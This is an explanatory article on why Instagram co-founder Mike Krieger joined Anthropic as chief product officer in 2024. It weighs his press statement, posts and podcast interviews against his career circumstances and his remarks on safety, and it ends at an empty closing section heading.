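# Mike Krieger's stated reasons for joining Anthropic in 2024

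## The appointment in May 2024 and what Krieger said that day

Mike Krieger is a Brazilian software engineer and entrepreneur who co-founded the photo-sharing service Instagram. On 15 May 2024 Anthropic, the AI company that makes the chatbot Claude, announced that he was joining as its first chief product officer, the executive in charge of what the company builds for its users. Krieger explained the move that day in a three-sentence statement in Anthropic's press release and a short personal post on LinkedIn and X. He gave longer answers in interviews later that year. The statement and the post came before any interviewer had pressed him, and they differ in ways that matter for judging his reasons.

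### Krieger and Anthropic in the spring of 2024

Krieger grew up in Brazil and moved to California in 2004 to attend Stanford University, where he met Kevin Systrom. They founded Instagram in 2010, and Facebook (now Meta) bought it two years later for $1 billion. Both stayed until 2018, according to *Instagram co-founder Mike Krieger joins OpenAI rival Anthropic* (Mc Gowran, 2024). Krieger was chief technology officer, and in his time there Instagram grew to a billion users and its engineering team to more than 450 people, NBC Washington reported, citing Anthropic's release. He and Systrom then built Rt.live, a 2020 tracker of how fast Covid-19 was spreading in each US state, and Artifact, an AI-based news app that they closed in the months before Anthropic hired him.

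Former OpenAI staff, including the siblings Dario and Daniela Amodei, had founded Anthropic about three years earlier, in 2021, because they wanted more emphasis on safety. Anthropic explained in its published core views on safety that the founders thought AI might change the world as much as the scientific and industrial revolutions had, and that they were not sure the change would be good. They were nonetheless building AI themselves, in open competition with OpenAI. In March 2024 Anthropic released Claude 3, a family of large language models (the systems that produce its chatbot's answers). According to VentureBeat's *Instagram co-founder joins Anthropic as chief product officer in fight against OpenAI*, the top model, Claude 3 Opus, was briefly the most powerful general-purpose language model in the world. It had lost that lead by the time Krieger arrived. OpenAI had updated GPT-4 Turbo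 and then released GPT-4o the week of his appointment, and both beat Claude 3 on most benchmarks.

Anthropic had plenty of money but few products. NBC Washington counted five funding deals in a year, worth about $7.3 billion, and listed Google, Salesforce and Amazon among the backers. A year earlier, Anthropic had offered only a first version of its chatbot, with no access for consumers. It launched its first smartphone app on 1 May 2024, together with Team, a subscription plan for businesses that it had tested with 30 to 50 customers in fields such as law, finance and health care. On 13 May it brought the Claude website, the app and the Team plan to Europe, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Adds Instagram Co-Founder Mike Krieger as Chief Product Officer*. The news list on Anthropic's website places Krieger's appointment between the European launch and an article of reflections on the Responsible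 Scaling Policy, the company's published rules on the tests and safeguards its models need as they grow more capable.

Anthropic put Krieger in charge of product engineering, product management and product design. The listed duties did not include training the models or testing them for danger. The release linked the job to building more applications for businesses and bringing Claude to a wider audience. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, said that Krieger's experience would help the company create new ways of using Claude, "particularly in the workplace". Krieger held the post until January 2026, when Anthropic announced his move to Labs, its team for experimental products.

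### The statement in the release

BGR printed Krieger's three-sentence statement in full. He began by saying that he had "long admired" Anthropic's "relentless focus on building capable and trustworthy AI systems", which he described as systems that empower humans and extend what technology can do. BGR took the focus on trustworthy systems to be one of his reasons for joining. That is a natural inference, but Krieger expressed admiration, excitement and belief without explicitly giving a reason for joining.

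The word "safety" does not occur in the statement either. The nearest word is "trustworthy", which has more than one meaning. A bank would call a chatbot trustworthy if it did not invent figures or leak documents, while a safety researcher would use the word for a model that does not deceive its users or help one of them build a weapon. Anthropic combines the two meanings. In *Making AI systems you can rely on*, it calls itself "safety-first", treats "reliable, trustworthy, and secure systems" as a collective responsibility, and says that "the market agrees". Krieger's adjective is therefore part of the company's own vocabulary of safety, and it is fair to count it as a safety reason, though Anthropic also uses safety as a selling point.

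He also used the word "capable" alongside it. He admired models that are both strong and trustworthy, which fits badly with the idea that he joined to slow the technology down.

In the middle sentence, Krieger said he was "thrilled to join the exceptional team at Anthropic" and wanted to "design and scale transformative products like Claude". The word "scale" fits his experience of taking a service to a billion users. Anthropic clearly had that experience in mind too, since its release cited the Instagram figures as part of its case for hiring him.

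Finally, Krieger said that AI's potential to do good in the world "is immense" and that Anthropic has "the talent, principles, and technology" to realise it. "Talent" and "technology" repeat his earlier points about the team and the capable systems, but "principles" is new. He did not say which principles he meant, and they could be anything from commitments on testing models before release to ordinary decency in business. Still, "principles" and "trustworthy" are the only words in the statement about how Anthropic conducts itself rather than how good it is at its work.

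Krieger's statement was more optimistic than Anthropic's account of its own founding. In that account, the founders expected AI to have an enormous impact but were unsure it would turn out well. Krieger also expected a large impact but mentioned no such doubt. The difference means little, since announcements of new executives rarely dwell on catastrophe, but nothing in his statement suggests that fear of what AI might do helped draw him to the company.

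### The post on LinkedIn and X

Krieger's personal post is looser in style. VentureBeat quoted it from LinkedIn. McKay's *Instagram Co-Founder Mike Krieger Joins Anthropic as Chief Product Officer* summarised a version on X in which Krieger praised the team's talent, empathy and pragmatism. Gruber (2024) published the longest excerpt on the blog Daring Fireball. The wording overlaps so heavily that Krieger seems to have posted much the same text on both sites. Gruber inserted "see" in square brackets to fix a sentence with a missing or wrong word, which is a small hint that no communications department had polished the post.

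Krieger wrote that Anthropic's research "continues to be at the forefront of AI", and that there is "tons of potential" to improve how people and companies get their work done when that research is paired with "thoughtful product development". On this account, Anthropic already had the research and needed product development, the job Krieger had just accepted. This reason for joining is about where his skills would be useful, which is different from admiring an employer's values.

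"As a two time entrepreneur", he added, he was excited by how Claude, "along with the right scaffolding and product features", could let more people innovate faster and more cheaply. Scaffolding is the software around a model that lets it carry out real tasks: tools, memory, permissions and connections to data. A model by itself only takes in text and returns text. If the owner of a small firm wants Claude to chase unpaid invoices, somebody has to connect it to the firm's accounts, record which customers have already had a reminder, and decide what it may send without the owner's approval. This is product work and doesn't require a better model. Most of it was still to be done in May 2024, because Anthropic mainly sold a chat window, plus an interface through which outside developers could build the rest themselves.

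So the remark about scaffolding amounts to a bet that a good model's usefulness depends heavily on the software built around it. It also shows that Krieger, who had been a founder twice, was thinking of founders with little money, who have to choose which jobs to hire for and which to leave undone.

Neither trust nor principles comes up in the passages that Gruber, VentureBeat and McKay relayed, and neither does safety. Set next to the release statement, the reasons line up like this:

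| Reason | Release statement | Post on LinkedIn and X |
|---|---|---|
| Safety, in a broad sense | "trustworthy", "principles" | absent from the published passages |
| The team | "exceptional team", "talent" | talent, empathy, pragmatism |
| Research and models | "capable", "technology" | research "at the forefront of AI" |
| Building products | "design and scale" | "thoughtful product development", "scaffolding" |
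| Benefit to others | a positive impact on the world | better ways for people and companies to work |
| Help for entrepreneurs | absent | faster and cheaper innovation |

The reasons Krieger gave in both texts do little to explain why he chose Anthropic in particular. OpenAI and Google also did research at the forefront of AI, and OpenAI had overtaken Claude 3 that same week. Both had products to build, and people at every large AI company say they want to benefit the world. The team is a better explanation, since empathy and pragmatism are qualities he could notice in particular people, but an outsider can't check it. Anthropic's reputation for caring about safety does distinguish it from its rivals, but Krieger alluded to that only in the release. So the only evidence from 15 May that safety decided his choice of company comes from the text he probably had less control over.

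### How much a release statement can prove

Communications staff often draft the quotations in a press release, and the person quoted approves or amends them. Krieger may have written every word of his, but it clearly resembles the quotation in Anthropic's announcement of another senior appointment six days later.

The new arrival on 21 May was Krishna Rao, Anthropic's first finance chief, according to Reuters' *AI startup Anthropic hires Airbnb veteran Krishna Rao as first CFO* (2024). Rao's career had little in common with Krieger's. He had studied economics and law, worked at the consultancy Bain and the private equity firm Blackstone, and helped Airbnb raise more than $10 billion, including its stock-market flotation. Yet his statement in Anthropic's (2024) release resembles Krieger's. Both are three sentences long. Like Krieger, Rao was "thrilled to join" and looked forward to working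 with "the exceptional team at Anthropic". Both used the word "transformative", Krieger for the products and Rao for the AI systems. Krieger admired the building of "AI systems that empower humans", and Rao felt drawn to a mission to build "AI systems that benefit humanity". Each also described his own role. Krieger would design and scale products, and Rao would lay "a strong financial foundation".

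Both statements even touch on safety. Krieger used the word "trustworthy", and Rao said that his work would support the "responsible development and deployment" of the technology. It looks as if an incoming executive's statement was expected to include one word of this kind.

Anthropic's praise for Krieger and Rao also matches. Dario Amodei called Krieger "a world-class engineer, builder, and leader" whose background would be "invaluable". Daniela Amodei called Rao "a world-class financial leader" whose expertise would be "essential". Both closed by welcoming the new man to "our leadership team". The quotations come from four people in two releases within a week, yet they share a structure as well as adjectives. A common drafter or template explains that better than coincidence does, though some of the wording is standard business English, and "thrilled to join" by itself would show nothing.

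This doesn't make Krieger insincere, since people often mean the conventional statements they sign. But the statement tells us little about his reasons, because it would probably have looked the same if he had not meant it. If he had wanted a big job at a well-funded company and given safety no more thought than the average technology executive, Anthropic would still have included a word like "trustworthy", and he would have had no reason to remove it. The statement does show that he was willing to publicly endorse the company's account of itself as careful and principled, which rules out little beyond his finding that account foolish or embarrassing.

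The post deserves more weight, though it was promotional too. Krieger's readers would have included future colleagues, possible recruits and customers, and his theme of getting work done matches the release's discussion of business applications and Dario Amodei's phrase about the workplace. The remark about entrepreneurs is the most likely of his statements that day to be his own thought in his own words, because it draws on his own history and has no parallel in his release statement or in Rao's. The published passages don't mention safety, but this is weaker evidence, since the post was short, the release had covered safety the same day, and Krieger could have cared about it without mentioning it on LinkedIn.

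One phrase in the release, "long admired", refers to the time before Krieger joined Anthropic, so his earlier conduct could in principle support it. In 2015 he and Kaitlyn Trigger, whom he married that year, committed $750,000 over two years to a partnership with the charity evaluator GiveWell, with 90 percent going to grants recommended through the Open Philanthropy Project. The gift suggests that he was interested in doing good methodically long before he had anything to gain from saying so. But it came six years before Anthropic existed, so it cannot show when he began to admire the company or what he admired about it.

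## A new job after a failed start-up, at a lab with few products

Four months into the job, Krieger gave a fuller account of his decision in a podcast interview for Decoder on 9 September 2024, transcribed in The Verge's *Anthropic’s Mike Krieger wants to build AI products*. When the host, Nilay Patel, asked how he had decided to go to Anthropic, Krieger said he had closed a start-up, could not face founding another, and then met a company with excellent researchers and hardly any products. Safety came up only later in the conversation.

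### The end of Artifact

The news app Artifact launched at the end of January 2023 and lasted about a year. Krieger and Systrom began to close it on 12 January 2024. The Verge reported that users immediately lost the ability to comment or post but could still read news until the end of February. In a farewell post quoted by Gruber (2024), Systrom attributed the decision to the size of the market. He wrote that a core group loved the app but was too small to justify more investment, and that the main drawback of continuing was that it took time that could go into things able to reach many millions of people.

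Krieger said that he and Systrom had worked on Artifact for about three years, including the time before launch. In mid-2023 they looked at its growth and listed the ideas they would feel foolish for not having tried. They spent the rest of the year trying them. Some helped a little, but none convinced them that the app was worth several more years.

Krieger was blunter in *Mike Krieger*, an episode of Lenny's Podcast from June 2025, where he estimated that the team put in ten units of effort for each unit of result. One problem was that the websites Artifact linked to showed phone readers newsletter sign-ups and full-screen video ads. Another was that people who loved the app didn't tell others about it, whereas Instagram had spread because its users posted their photos on other networks. The team also worked remotely, which Krieger thought made changing course much harder. He added that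 by then AI was starting to change everything, and a news app seemed less and less like the best way for him to influence it. If his memory is right, he was already leaning towards AI before Anthropic contacted him.

Krieger and Systrom sold Artifact's technology to Yahoo, which used it to relaunch Yahoo News in about ten weeks, with almost full-time help from the Artifact team. Krieger told Patel that they had weighed the price, the size of Yahoo's audience (about 100 million people a month, by his estimate) and how little Yahoo would ask of them after the handover. He did not call the sale a great success, but it left him free to take a new job in the spring of 2024.

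### Founding, investing or joining

By his own account, Krieger had "a bit of an identity crisis" at the start of that year. He felt he only knew how to start companies, and probably only with Systrom. He asked himself what he liked about starting them: knowing the team from the first day, having autonomy, trusting his partners, and working on large problems with a lot of open space. He still wanted all of that, but after three hard years on his last company, he did not want to start another.

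Rich former founders often become investors, but Krieger did not want to invest full-time, because he thinks of himself as a builder. He considered taking time off and starting a company later, and might well have done so if an old friend had not written to him.

Krieger's friend Joel Lewenstein, Anthropic's head of design, messaged him about the job. The two had built their first iPhone apps together at Stanford in 2007. Krieger said on Lenny's Podcast that Lewenstein told him Anthropic was looking for a chief product officer and asked whether he would consider joining something rather than starting something. Claude 3 had just come out, which dates the message to March 2024 or soon after, so recruiting him took about ten weeks at most. Krieger concluded from the new models that the research team was good, saw that the product was still at an early stage, and agreed to meet Daniela Amodei,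 the company's president.

Krieger told Patel that Anthropic came closest to combining the things he wanted: the team he would have hoped to build if he had been the founder, so much to do that he woke up each day "both excited and daunted", and enough momentum and scale that he would not be starting from nothing. He did not list autonomy, which he had just named among the pleasures of founding. Anthropic already had its values and habits, including a nickname for employees, "ants", that he might have argued against if he had arrived sooner.

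Daniela Amodei helped persuade Krieger by telling him that he felt like the eighth co-founder Anthropic had never had, the one for product. Anthropic had seven co-founders, none of them a product specialist. Her compliment made a senior post at a three-year-old company seem close to founding one. Krieger acknowledged that she might have been selling him the job, but said that it worked.

Krieger gave this account four months into a prominent job, so he had reason to tell a tidy story about how he got it. His list of three attractions reads like something he worked out afterwards, since it describes Anthropic rather well and shows little sign of being a test he had applied to employers in general. The parts about the failed app, the crisis and his dependence on Systrom seem more believable, because they do nothing to promote Anthropic and he had no need to include them.

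His later conduct also fits this explanation. According to Sources' *Anthropic's hunt to find the next Claude Code*, published in May 2026, Krieger told Daniela Amodei in the autumn of 2025 that he wanted to leave and start a company. The product organisation had grown to several hundred people, and the work had drifted away from what he was good at. He stayed to run an enlarged version of Labs, a group staffed mostly by former founders. He had taken the job because it felt a little like founding a company, and he nearly quit when it stopped feeling that way. This is better evidence of his motives than anything he said in 2024, because acting on them meant giving something up.

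Krieger's other interviews agree with his account on Decoder, though they are weaker evidence because he is the source each time. On Lenny's Podcast he again said that he had needed a break from starting from zero. South Park Commons, a start-up community and investor, interviewed him while he was new at Anthropic and focused on what it calls the "-1 to 0" phases of a career, when a person has yet to work out what to do next.

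### A research lab with a small product team

Krieger told Patel that he joined Anthropic partly because its research team was "incredible" and its product efforts were "so nascent". In the same interview he made a much broader claim, that AI models in general were years ahead of the products built on them. That claim needs different evidence, and he did not give it as a reason for taking the job.

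By September 2024 Anthropic had more than 700 employees, and just over 100 of them worked on product. The rest worked on research, fine-tuning (the later training that shapes how a model behaves), safety, sales and the systems that run the models for customers. Krieger compared the company to a crab with one enormous claw. The imbalance was even greater when he joined in May, when sources put product and engineering at only about 30 people. If both figures count the same kind of staff, the team more than tripled in four months.

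Headcount is a poor measure of how good a company's products are, though. Instagram had 500 engineers when Krieger left, and he doubted that they got more done than 250 would have. At Anthropic, he hoped to have Claude do more of the product team's work rather than double the team. By that reasoning, a small team could have been an advantage. The stronger evidence is how little Anthropic had to sell in May 2024.

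Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code, a tool that lets Claude write and run software, later gave a reason for the lack of products. In Platformer's *Claude Code's creator on the end of the software engineer* (2026), he recalled that early on Anthropic "didn't actually know if it wanted to build products at all". He said any product it did build had to concern coding, because that would help the company train better coding models and study safety. Cherny joined only in September 2024, so he was presumably repeating what colleagues had told him about the earliest period. Still, his account suggests that the lack of products was partly deliberate. Anthropic's researchers had been unsure whether products would serve the research, and Krieger's job was to settle that question.

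### Five years of work for a model that never improves

When Patel said he could not see how language models would do everything people promised, Krieger replied that current models could do some of it and not the rest. He then described a mental exercise he used with his team, in which all of Anthropic's researchers fell asleep for five years, like Rip Van Winkle. He thought the product staff would still have five years of work building on what existing models could do.

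He was already a manager at Anthropic when he said this, and it was partly a challenge to his staff, since he added that they would be terrible at their jobs if they couldn't think of enough to build. Nothing in the interview suggests that he had reached the five-year figure before he took the job. He expressed a similar view in his May post, in the remark about scaffolding, but gave no number of years.

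Krieger thought Claude lacked memory. He called it "a very intelligent amnesiac" because it began each new conversation with no knowledge of earlier ones. A consultant who had explained a client's business to Claude on Monday had to explain it again on Tuesday. Software can fix much of this without changing the model, by storing notes and giving Claude the relevant ones when a new chat begins.

He also wanted Claude to become a colleague as well as an assistant, and he thought the work of getting there was "way less sexy than people think". A new employee in a finance department gets an account, access to certain files, a spending limit, and someone to call when a payment goes wrong. Claude would need equivalents of all these before a company could let it act alone, and making the model more intelligent would not solve these problems of permissions, identity and coordination.

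The third difficulty was that setting Claude up for a task often took longer than doing the task. Krieger's example was a chore he faced that day: combining his teams' planning documents into one, writing a summary that tied them together and sending it to three people. He thought Claude could not quite do it without a lot of scaffolding, and he could have done the job himself in the time it would take to build that.

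Suppose the chore takes a manager an hour a week, setting Claude up takes ten hours, and checking Claude's draft takes 40 minutes each time. She saves 20 minutes a week, so she needs 30 weeks to recover the ten hours. A better product, with a ready-made connection to the company's documents, might cut the set-up to one hour, which she would recover in three weeks. A better model would also help. If she trusted its drafts enough to check them in ten minutes, she would save 50 minutes a week and recover the original ten hours in 12 weeks.

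So this example, like some of Krieger's others, is not only about products. He told Patel that his test of progress was whether he could email Claude a request and get back, an hour later, something better than an instant chat reply, because Claude had looked things up, criticised its own work and tried again. He called how long a model could work independently "the big open question", and progress on it would depend largely on continued research.

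### What Labs built, and what the models contributed

Labs is the closest thing to a test of Krieger's view. He told Patel that Anthropic set up this small team right after he arrived, to put designers and engineers next to the researchers and have them build prototypes before the research was finished. Field, a reporter at The Verge, wrote that it started in mid-2024 with two members. Cherny told Platformer that he built Claude Code there, while a colleague built the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way of connecting AI models to outside tools and data. He said another colleague made Skills, and two more made the desktop app. He recalled that all this took a few months and that those five people were more or less the whole team.

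Claude Code began almost by accident. Cherny wanted to learn how Anthropic's developer interface worked, so he spent a couple of days making a crude program that ran in a terminal, the text window where engineers type commands. When he asked it what music he was listening to, Claude wrote a short script, in a language Cherny did not know, that opened his music player and found out. He posted the result to colleagues and got only two reactions, but a few weeks after he began handing the program out, much of the company was using it every day. By January 2026, Anthropic was describing it as a product that had gone from research preview to a billion dollars in six months.

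Cherny called what he had found a "product overhang", meaning that the model could already do something but nobody had built the product that let it. He said in 2026 that he still had the same feeling. On Lenny's Podcast, Krieger also used the word "overhang", for the gap between what models and products can do and what people do with them day to day. Their agreement isn't independent evidence, since they worked at the same company and plainly shared the vocabulary. The music script is better evidence because it needed only an existing model and a way for that model to run commands on a computer, yet the model could do something its makers had not thought to ask of it.

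But the models kept improving afterwards. Cherny said that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the model at the time, was "not very good yet", and that coding products used it for little more than finishing a line that a programmer had begun. Early versions of Claude Code could work for perhaps 30 seconds before going wrong. By 2026 he was running hundreds of agents overnight, sometimes thousands, for five to 20 hours each, or 600 to 2,400 times as long. Better software around the model must account for some of the increase, and Cherny did not estimate how much, but it seems unlikely that better permissions and a memory could have got the 2024 model most of the way there.

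Other companies' experience is more direct evidence against Krieger's view. Lenny Rachitsky, the podcast's host, told him that the founders of Cursor, Lovable and Bolt, which all sell AI tools for building software, had said 3.5 Sonnet finally made their products work. Krieger agreed that such firms had been trying before then and had got stuck. In those cases, the companies began building their products before there was a good enough model.

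Krieger's view also seems to have shifted. He based the five-year remark on what he called his default belief, that everything takes longer than people think, including research. By June 2025 he was taking Dario Amodei's forecasts of rapid progress "a lot more seriously", after seeing several come true. He had also become convinced that Anthropic's best products came from product staff working with researchers while a model was still in training, and that taking a finished model and prompting it a little was "just not enough". A product team that works this way could not carry on for five years without the researchers.

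He had not entirely given up the idea. In the same interview he said that Claude's ability to find and fix users' complaints by itself was limited more by its access to the right information than by its reasoning. The record as a whole seems to support this view. In 2024 existing models could do useful work that nobody had yet built the software for, and a handful of people at Labs quickly proved it. It is unclear whether there was five years' worth of such work, because research continued and the most successful products improved along with the models.

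Krieger's decision depended only on the narrower claim that Anthropic was good at research and had barely begun on products, and that claim was true.

### Which other jobs these reasons rule out

Krieger's account explains well why he did not found a company or become an investor in 2024. He was tired of founding and wanted to build. In 2025 he added that he did not envy AI founders, who had to worry about being crushed by the large labs, and that this was perhaps part of why he had preferred to join a lab.

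This account does much less to explain why Krieger joined Anthropic rather than a competitor. Several AI companies had a strong team, plenty to do and momentum in the spring of 2024. The lack of products rules out some of them, because OpenAI, for example, had already built the world's most popular chatbot and had less left for a newcomer to build. But another young lab with good researchers and few products would have met the same criteria. Krieger did not tell Patel or Rachitsky that he had compared Anthropic with such a lab, or that anyone else had made him an offer. As he told it, a friend wrote at the right moment, and each conversation after that made him think "this could be it".

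Chance may have had a lot to do with Krieger's choice of Anthropic. If Lewenstein had been head of design somewhere else, Krieger could have gone there for the same reasons, unless something about Anthropic, such as its attitude to safety, would have made him turn down other companies.

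## Safety as a reason to choose Anthropic

Krieger gave Patel two reasons for preferring Anthropic to other AI companies, both concerning harm: its founders had made the risks of AI part of their reason for starting the company, and Claude produced only text and code. He mentioned neither when Patel asked how he had made the decision, but gave them later in the Decoder interview, when Patel asked about angry artists and about Instagram's effect on teenagers.

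### Instagram's harms and the founding story

Patel said that Instagram's photo filters had hurt the self-image of teenage girls, and that some studies found a similar problem among boys. He asked how Krieger, having lived through that, thought about the risks of Anthropic's products. Krieger did not address the claim about filters. He recalled telling a coach that he wanted his next company to have as much impact as Instagram. The coach replied that no "cosmic ledger" would ever show him how much impact he'd had, and asked how he would weigh the good against the bad.

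Krieger told Patel that he was very optimistic about AI, but that if he was going to work on it, he wanted a company where the risks and their mitigation were "as foundational to the founding story" as the technology's promise. He said this was part of why he had joined. He thought staff at such a company would keep asking whether to launch something, change it, constrain it or explain its limits, questions that people would skip if they assumed they were building a force for good. He gave the example of Instagram, where building a comment system meant also needing a bullying filter. Instagram had comments from its launch in 2010 but introduced that filter only in 2018, so he had good reason to want work on such protections to start earlier.

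Safety was a condition that Krieger set for his employer. It helps explain why he chose Anthropic over other labs, which his career reasons don't, but it doesn't explain why he wanted to work on AI at all. It counts against Meta, his old employer, and Google, since both added AI to large advertising businesses. It is harder to apply to OpenAI, which was also founded partly out of concern about the technology. Its founders announced it in 2015 as a non-profit that would develop AI for the benefit of humanity. To reject OpenAI on this ground, Krieger would have had to decide that the company had moved away from its original aims, as Anthropic's founders evidently decided when they left.

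AI companies can also easily acquire a founding story about safety. Patel repeated a friend's joke that every week somebody quit a job to start another safer AI company, and asked whether there were really things Anthropic would not do.

### What he saw after he arrived

Krieger answered "Yes, deeply" and told him about Golden Gate Claude. In Krieger's second week at Anthropic, its researchers published a paper on interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. They had found a feature, a pattern in the model's internal activity, that corresponded to the Golden Gate Bridge. When they amplified it, Claude behaved as if it were the bridge. When asked how it was, it might reply that it was feeling International Orange, the colour of the bridge's paint. Somebody suggested on the company's Slack, almost in passing, that they release this version to the public, and it was on the website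 about 24 hours later.

In those 24 hours the staff also ran safety evaluations, which test whether a model can cause or assist harm. These took less time than they would for a new model because this was a variant of an existing one. The staff also considered dangers specific to this version. People have killed themselves at the bridge, so the staff wanted to be sure that a chatbot posing as the bridge would not guide anyone towards suicide.

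Anthropic gave up little by running the checks. They fit into a day, and no revenue depended on the joke, which the company withdrew after about two days. Krieger himself called the example trivial. He had noticed that nobody asked whether to run the evaluations, which is evidence of roughly the kind of habit he said he had wanted.

His other example involved a real delay. Artifacts, a Claude feature released in June 2024 and unrelated to his news app, shows documents, code and small apps beside the chat. Anthropic planned to let users publish their work from Artifacts on the web, which raised a problem Krieger knew from nearly ten years at Instagram. The team had to work out whether users had names, how someone would report a bad page, how staff would take it down, and whether business accounts needed different rules. Krieger was eager to ship, but the launch slipped by a week and a half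 while his colleagues settled these questions.

The delay was a real sacrifice by Krieger's own standards, since he told Patel that shipping a week sooner had sometimes been a matter of survival in Instagram's early days. But any well-run web company would want a way to report abuse before it hosted strangers' pages. The delay suggests that Anthropic took moderation seriously, though it is weak evidence of how seriously the company took the larger dangers that its founders had left OpenAI to work on.

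The Responsible Scaling Policy addresses those dangers more directly. Krieger admitted to feeling impatient when a model was ready but the policy's tests were still on the schedule. He said that product and research staff did not see the tests as an obstacle, because they were "why this company exists". The delays affected models that Anthropic sold, which makes them a better test than Golden Gate Claude. However, Krieger was describing a general attitude, and he gave no example of a release that the tests had stopped.

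Krieger hesitated before telling Patel about the second company-wide meeting after he joined, where an early employee stood up and said that it would still be a good outcome if the mission succeeded and the company failed. Krieger thought no one at Instagram would have said this. He would have been "super bummed" if Instagram had helped people see the world more beautifully and then gone under. An Anthropic employee could apparently say this in front of the new head of product without embarrassment. But it is easy to say at a well-funded company, and it does not show what Anthropic would give up if safety and survival came into conflict.

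All of these stories come from Krieger and happened after he had taken the job. They can show that Anthropic met his hopes, at least in his eyes, but they could not have influenced his decision in the spring of 2024. At that point he had to rely on the company's public reputation and his conversations with its leaders. On Lenny's Podcast, he recalled that in those conversations the founders had struck him as free of grandiosity and honest about what they didn't know, and that their shared view of how to do AI responsibly "just resonated". This is the best evidence that safety was part of his decision when he made it, although he gave this account after a year as an Anthropic employee.

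### Text and code only

Krieger gave his other safety-related reason when Patel told him that many creative people saw AI as a moral dilemma. Patel had received some of the angriest emails in the show's history after interviewing Adobe's chief executive about the company's image generator. Krieger said he often discussed the subject with a musician friend, and he called the question "a big part of why I ended up at Anthropic".

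Krieger argued that Claude could take in text and images but produced only text, including code. Anthropic was not trying to make Hollywood-style video, realistic images or music. Claude's text was also meant to be tailored to the person asking, not to reproduce existing material. Krieger thought hard questions remained, but fewer of them, and called this "a strong contributor" to his wanting to be at Anthropic rather than elsewhere.

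Of the reasons Krieger gave in 2024, this one distinguishes Anthropic most clearly from its main rival, OpenAI, because outsiders can check it. OpenAI was selling an image generator when he joined Anthropic, and it had shown a video model, Sora, in February 2024. Someone uneasy about machines replacing illustrators and film crews had a clear reason to prefer Anthropic.

Yet Krieger attributed the limit on Claude's output partly to Anthropic's research focus and partly to its product focus, either of which could change. He did not say that the company had set the limit for the sake of artists. Writers are creative workers too, as he acknowledged when he said he didn't mean that text was less creative than other things. And many of Claude's critics objected to the material it was trained on, which a limit on output did not address.

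When Patel asked where the training data came from, Krieger said that most of it came from crawling the web and that Anthropic licensed some other sources. He said the company respected robots.txt, the file website owners use to tell crawlers which pages to leave alone, and did not scrape YouTube or Instagram.

Patel then brought up a lawsuit by a group of authors who said Anthropic had illegally trained Claude on their books. They sued in August 2024, so the case cannot have influenced Krieger's decision in the spring. But music publishers had sued Anthropic over song lyrics in October 2023, so even before he joined, producing only text had not kept the company out of a copyright dispute with the music business.

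In June 2025 Judge William Alsup ruled in the authors' case that training Claude on the books was fair use, which American copyright law permits. He also ruled that fair use did not cover the pirated copies Anthropic had downloaded to build a permanent library. That September Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 a book, to settle the claims. Krieger's remark about tailored text held up reasonably well, since the authors had not claimed that Claude gave users copies of their work. But his remark concerned the model's output, and the settlement was over how Anthropic had obtained the books.

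Krieger did not comment on the merits of the suit. Asked whether a product could become so useful that people would forgive the way it was made, he said it depended on the use. He thought a company selling an "anything box" threatened everyone's work at once, and it was better to choose a few things to be good at. He used Claude to write code, and someone he knew used it to soften long messages. He was less sure about novels. His wife had built a prototype for writing them, and he said the models were still poor at keeping track of characters through a whole book.

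Claude's restriction to text and code also protected visual artists less than it might seem to, because code can produce images. By June 2025 the record producer Rick Rubin had used Claude to make art and visualisations for *The Way of Code*, a collaboration with Anthropic that Krieger praised on Lenny's Podcast. In April 2026 Krieger resigned from the board of the design-software company Figma after reports that he would offer a competing product. A model can compete with designers without generating photographs or film. In 2024 the restriction had been a fair reason for someone worried about artists to prefer Anthropic, but it was becoming a poor guide to whose work Claude could do.

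### The strongest reason, a year later

In June 2025 Krieger ranked his reasons differently. He told Lenny Rachitsky that he had watched the models improve in early 2024 and concluded that his children would unavoidably grow up in a world with AI. He had asked himself where he could best spend his time to "nudge things towards going well". He thought Anthropic could contribute a lot to this, and said the chance to play a part had been "the strongest reason to join".

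With Patel in 2024, Krieger treated safety as a condition. If he was going to work on AI, he wanted to do it somewhere careful. Here, in 2025, he made safety the purpose of the move. That purpose would give him a reason to seek out an AI company, whereas the condition alone would have left him free to work in another field.

Krieger's answers differed largely because the two hosts asked him different questions. Patel had just spent several minutes on the end of the Artifact news app when he asked how Krieger had decided to go to Anthropic, so it was natural for Krieger to talk about his career. Rachitsky had been discussing *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI becomes extremely capable within a few years, and asked how to avoid its frightening outcome. The chapter list in Lenny's Newsletter's *Anthropic's CPO on what comes next* places that exchange under a heading about scary scenarios, about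 25 minutes before a separate chapter on how Anthropic recruited him. When Rachitsky reached the recruitment, Krieger told much the same career story as in 2024, so his safety answer added to that account rather than replacing it.

However, the difference in questions doesn't explain Krieger's use of the word "strongest". He brought up why he joined without Rachitsky asking, and gave more weight to helping AI go well than to the reasons he had given Patel first.

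By June 2025, Krieger expected AI to progress faster than he had a year earlier. He described having two tabs open, one with *AI 2027* and one with his own product strategy, and wondering whether he was a character in the story. Expecting drastic change within a few years would give him more reason to think about his children's future. If his sense of urgency grew at Anthropic, he may have unintentionally remembered it as a larger part of his decision in spring 2024 than it was.

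A less generous reading is that Krieger had learned the company's preferred story. The idea of making AI go well is close to Anthropic's own account of why it exists, and he said that many people in the industry thought this way, "especially at Anthropic". He was also speaking in the week of a major model launch, when an executive's personal reasons serve as publicity. However, he spent part of the same interview on his failed app and his management mistakes, and the children are a more personal detail than anything in the press release, where the closest he came to mentioning safety was the word "trustworthy". An outsider would struggle to distinguish the company's influence from a sincere change of mind, since people who spend a year among colleagues with a strong shared purpose often come to hold it themselves.

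His near-departure a few months later fits the new ranking poorly. He could have tried to help AI go well from a start-up, but he wanted to leave because he was dissatisfied with his job, which is a career reason. Concern for how AI would turn out was probably a real part of his decision in 2024, and he probably gave it more weight in hindsight. Career reasons better explain both his joining and his near-departure.

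### An earlier link to people worried about AI

Krieger and Trigger's 2015 gift through GiveWell predates Anthropic. The Open Philanthropy Project, which recommended most of the grants, later became one of the largest funders of work on the risks of advanced AI. Holden Karnofsky, the GiveWell co-founder who announced the partnership, became one of the best-known advocates of taking those risks seriously. In 2017 he married Daniela Amodei, who later helped recruit Krieger.

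Nine years before his appointment, Krieger therefore had a public connection to people who would shape the debate about AI risk. But he and Trigger had backed the project's grants across many causes, so he may not have shared every concern of the people who ran it. Krieger did not mention the gift when he told Patel and Rachitsky how Anthropic had recruited him.

### Defending the warnings in 2026

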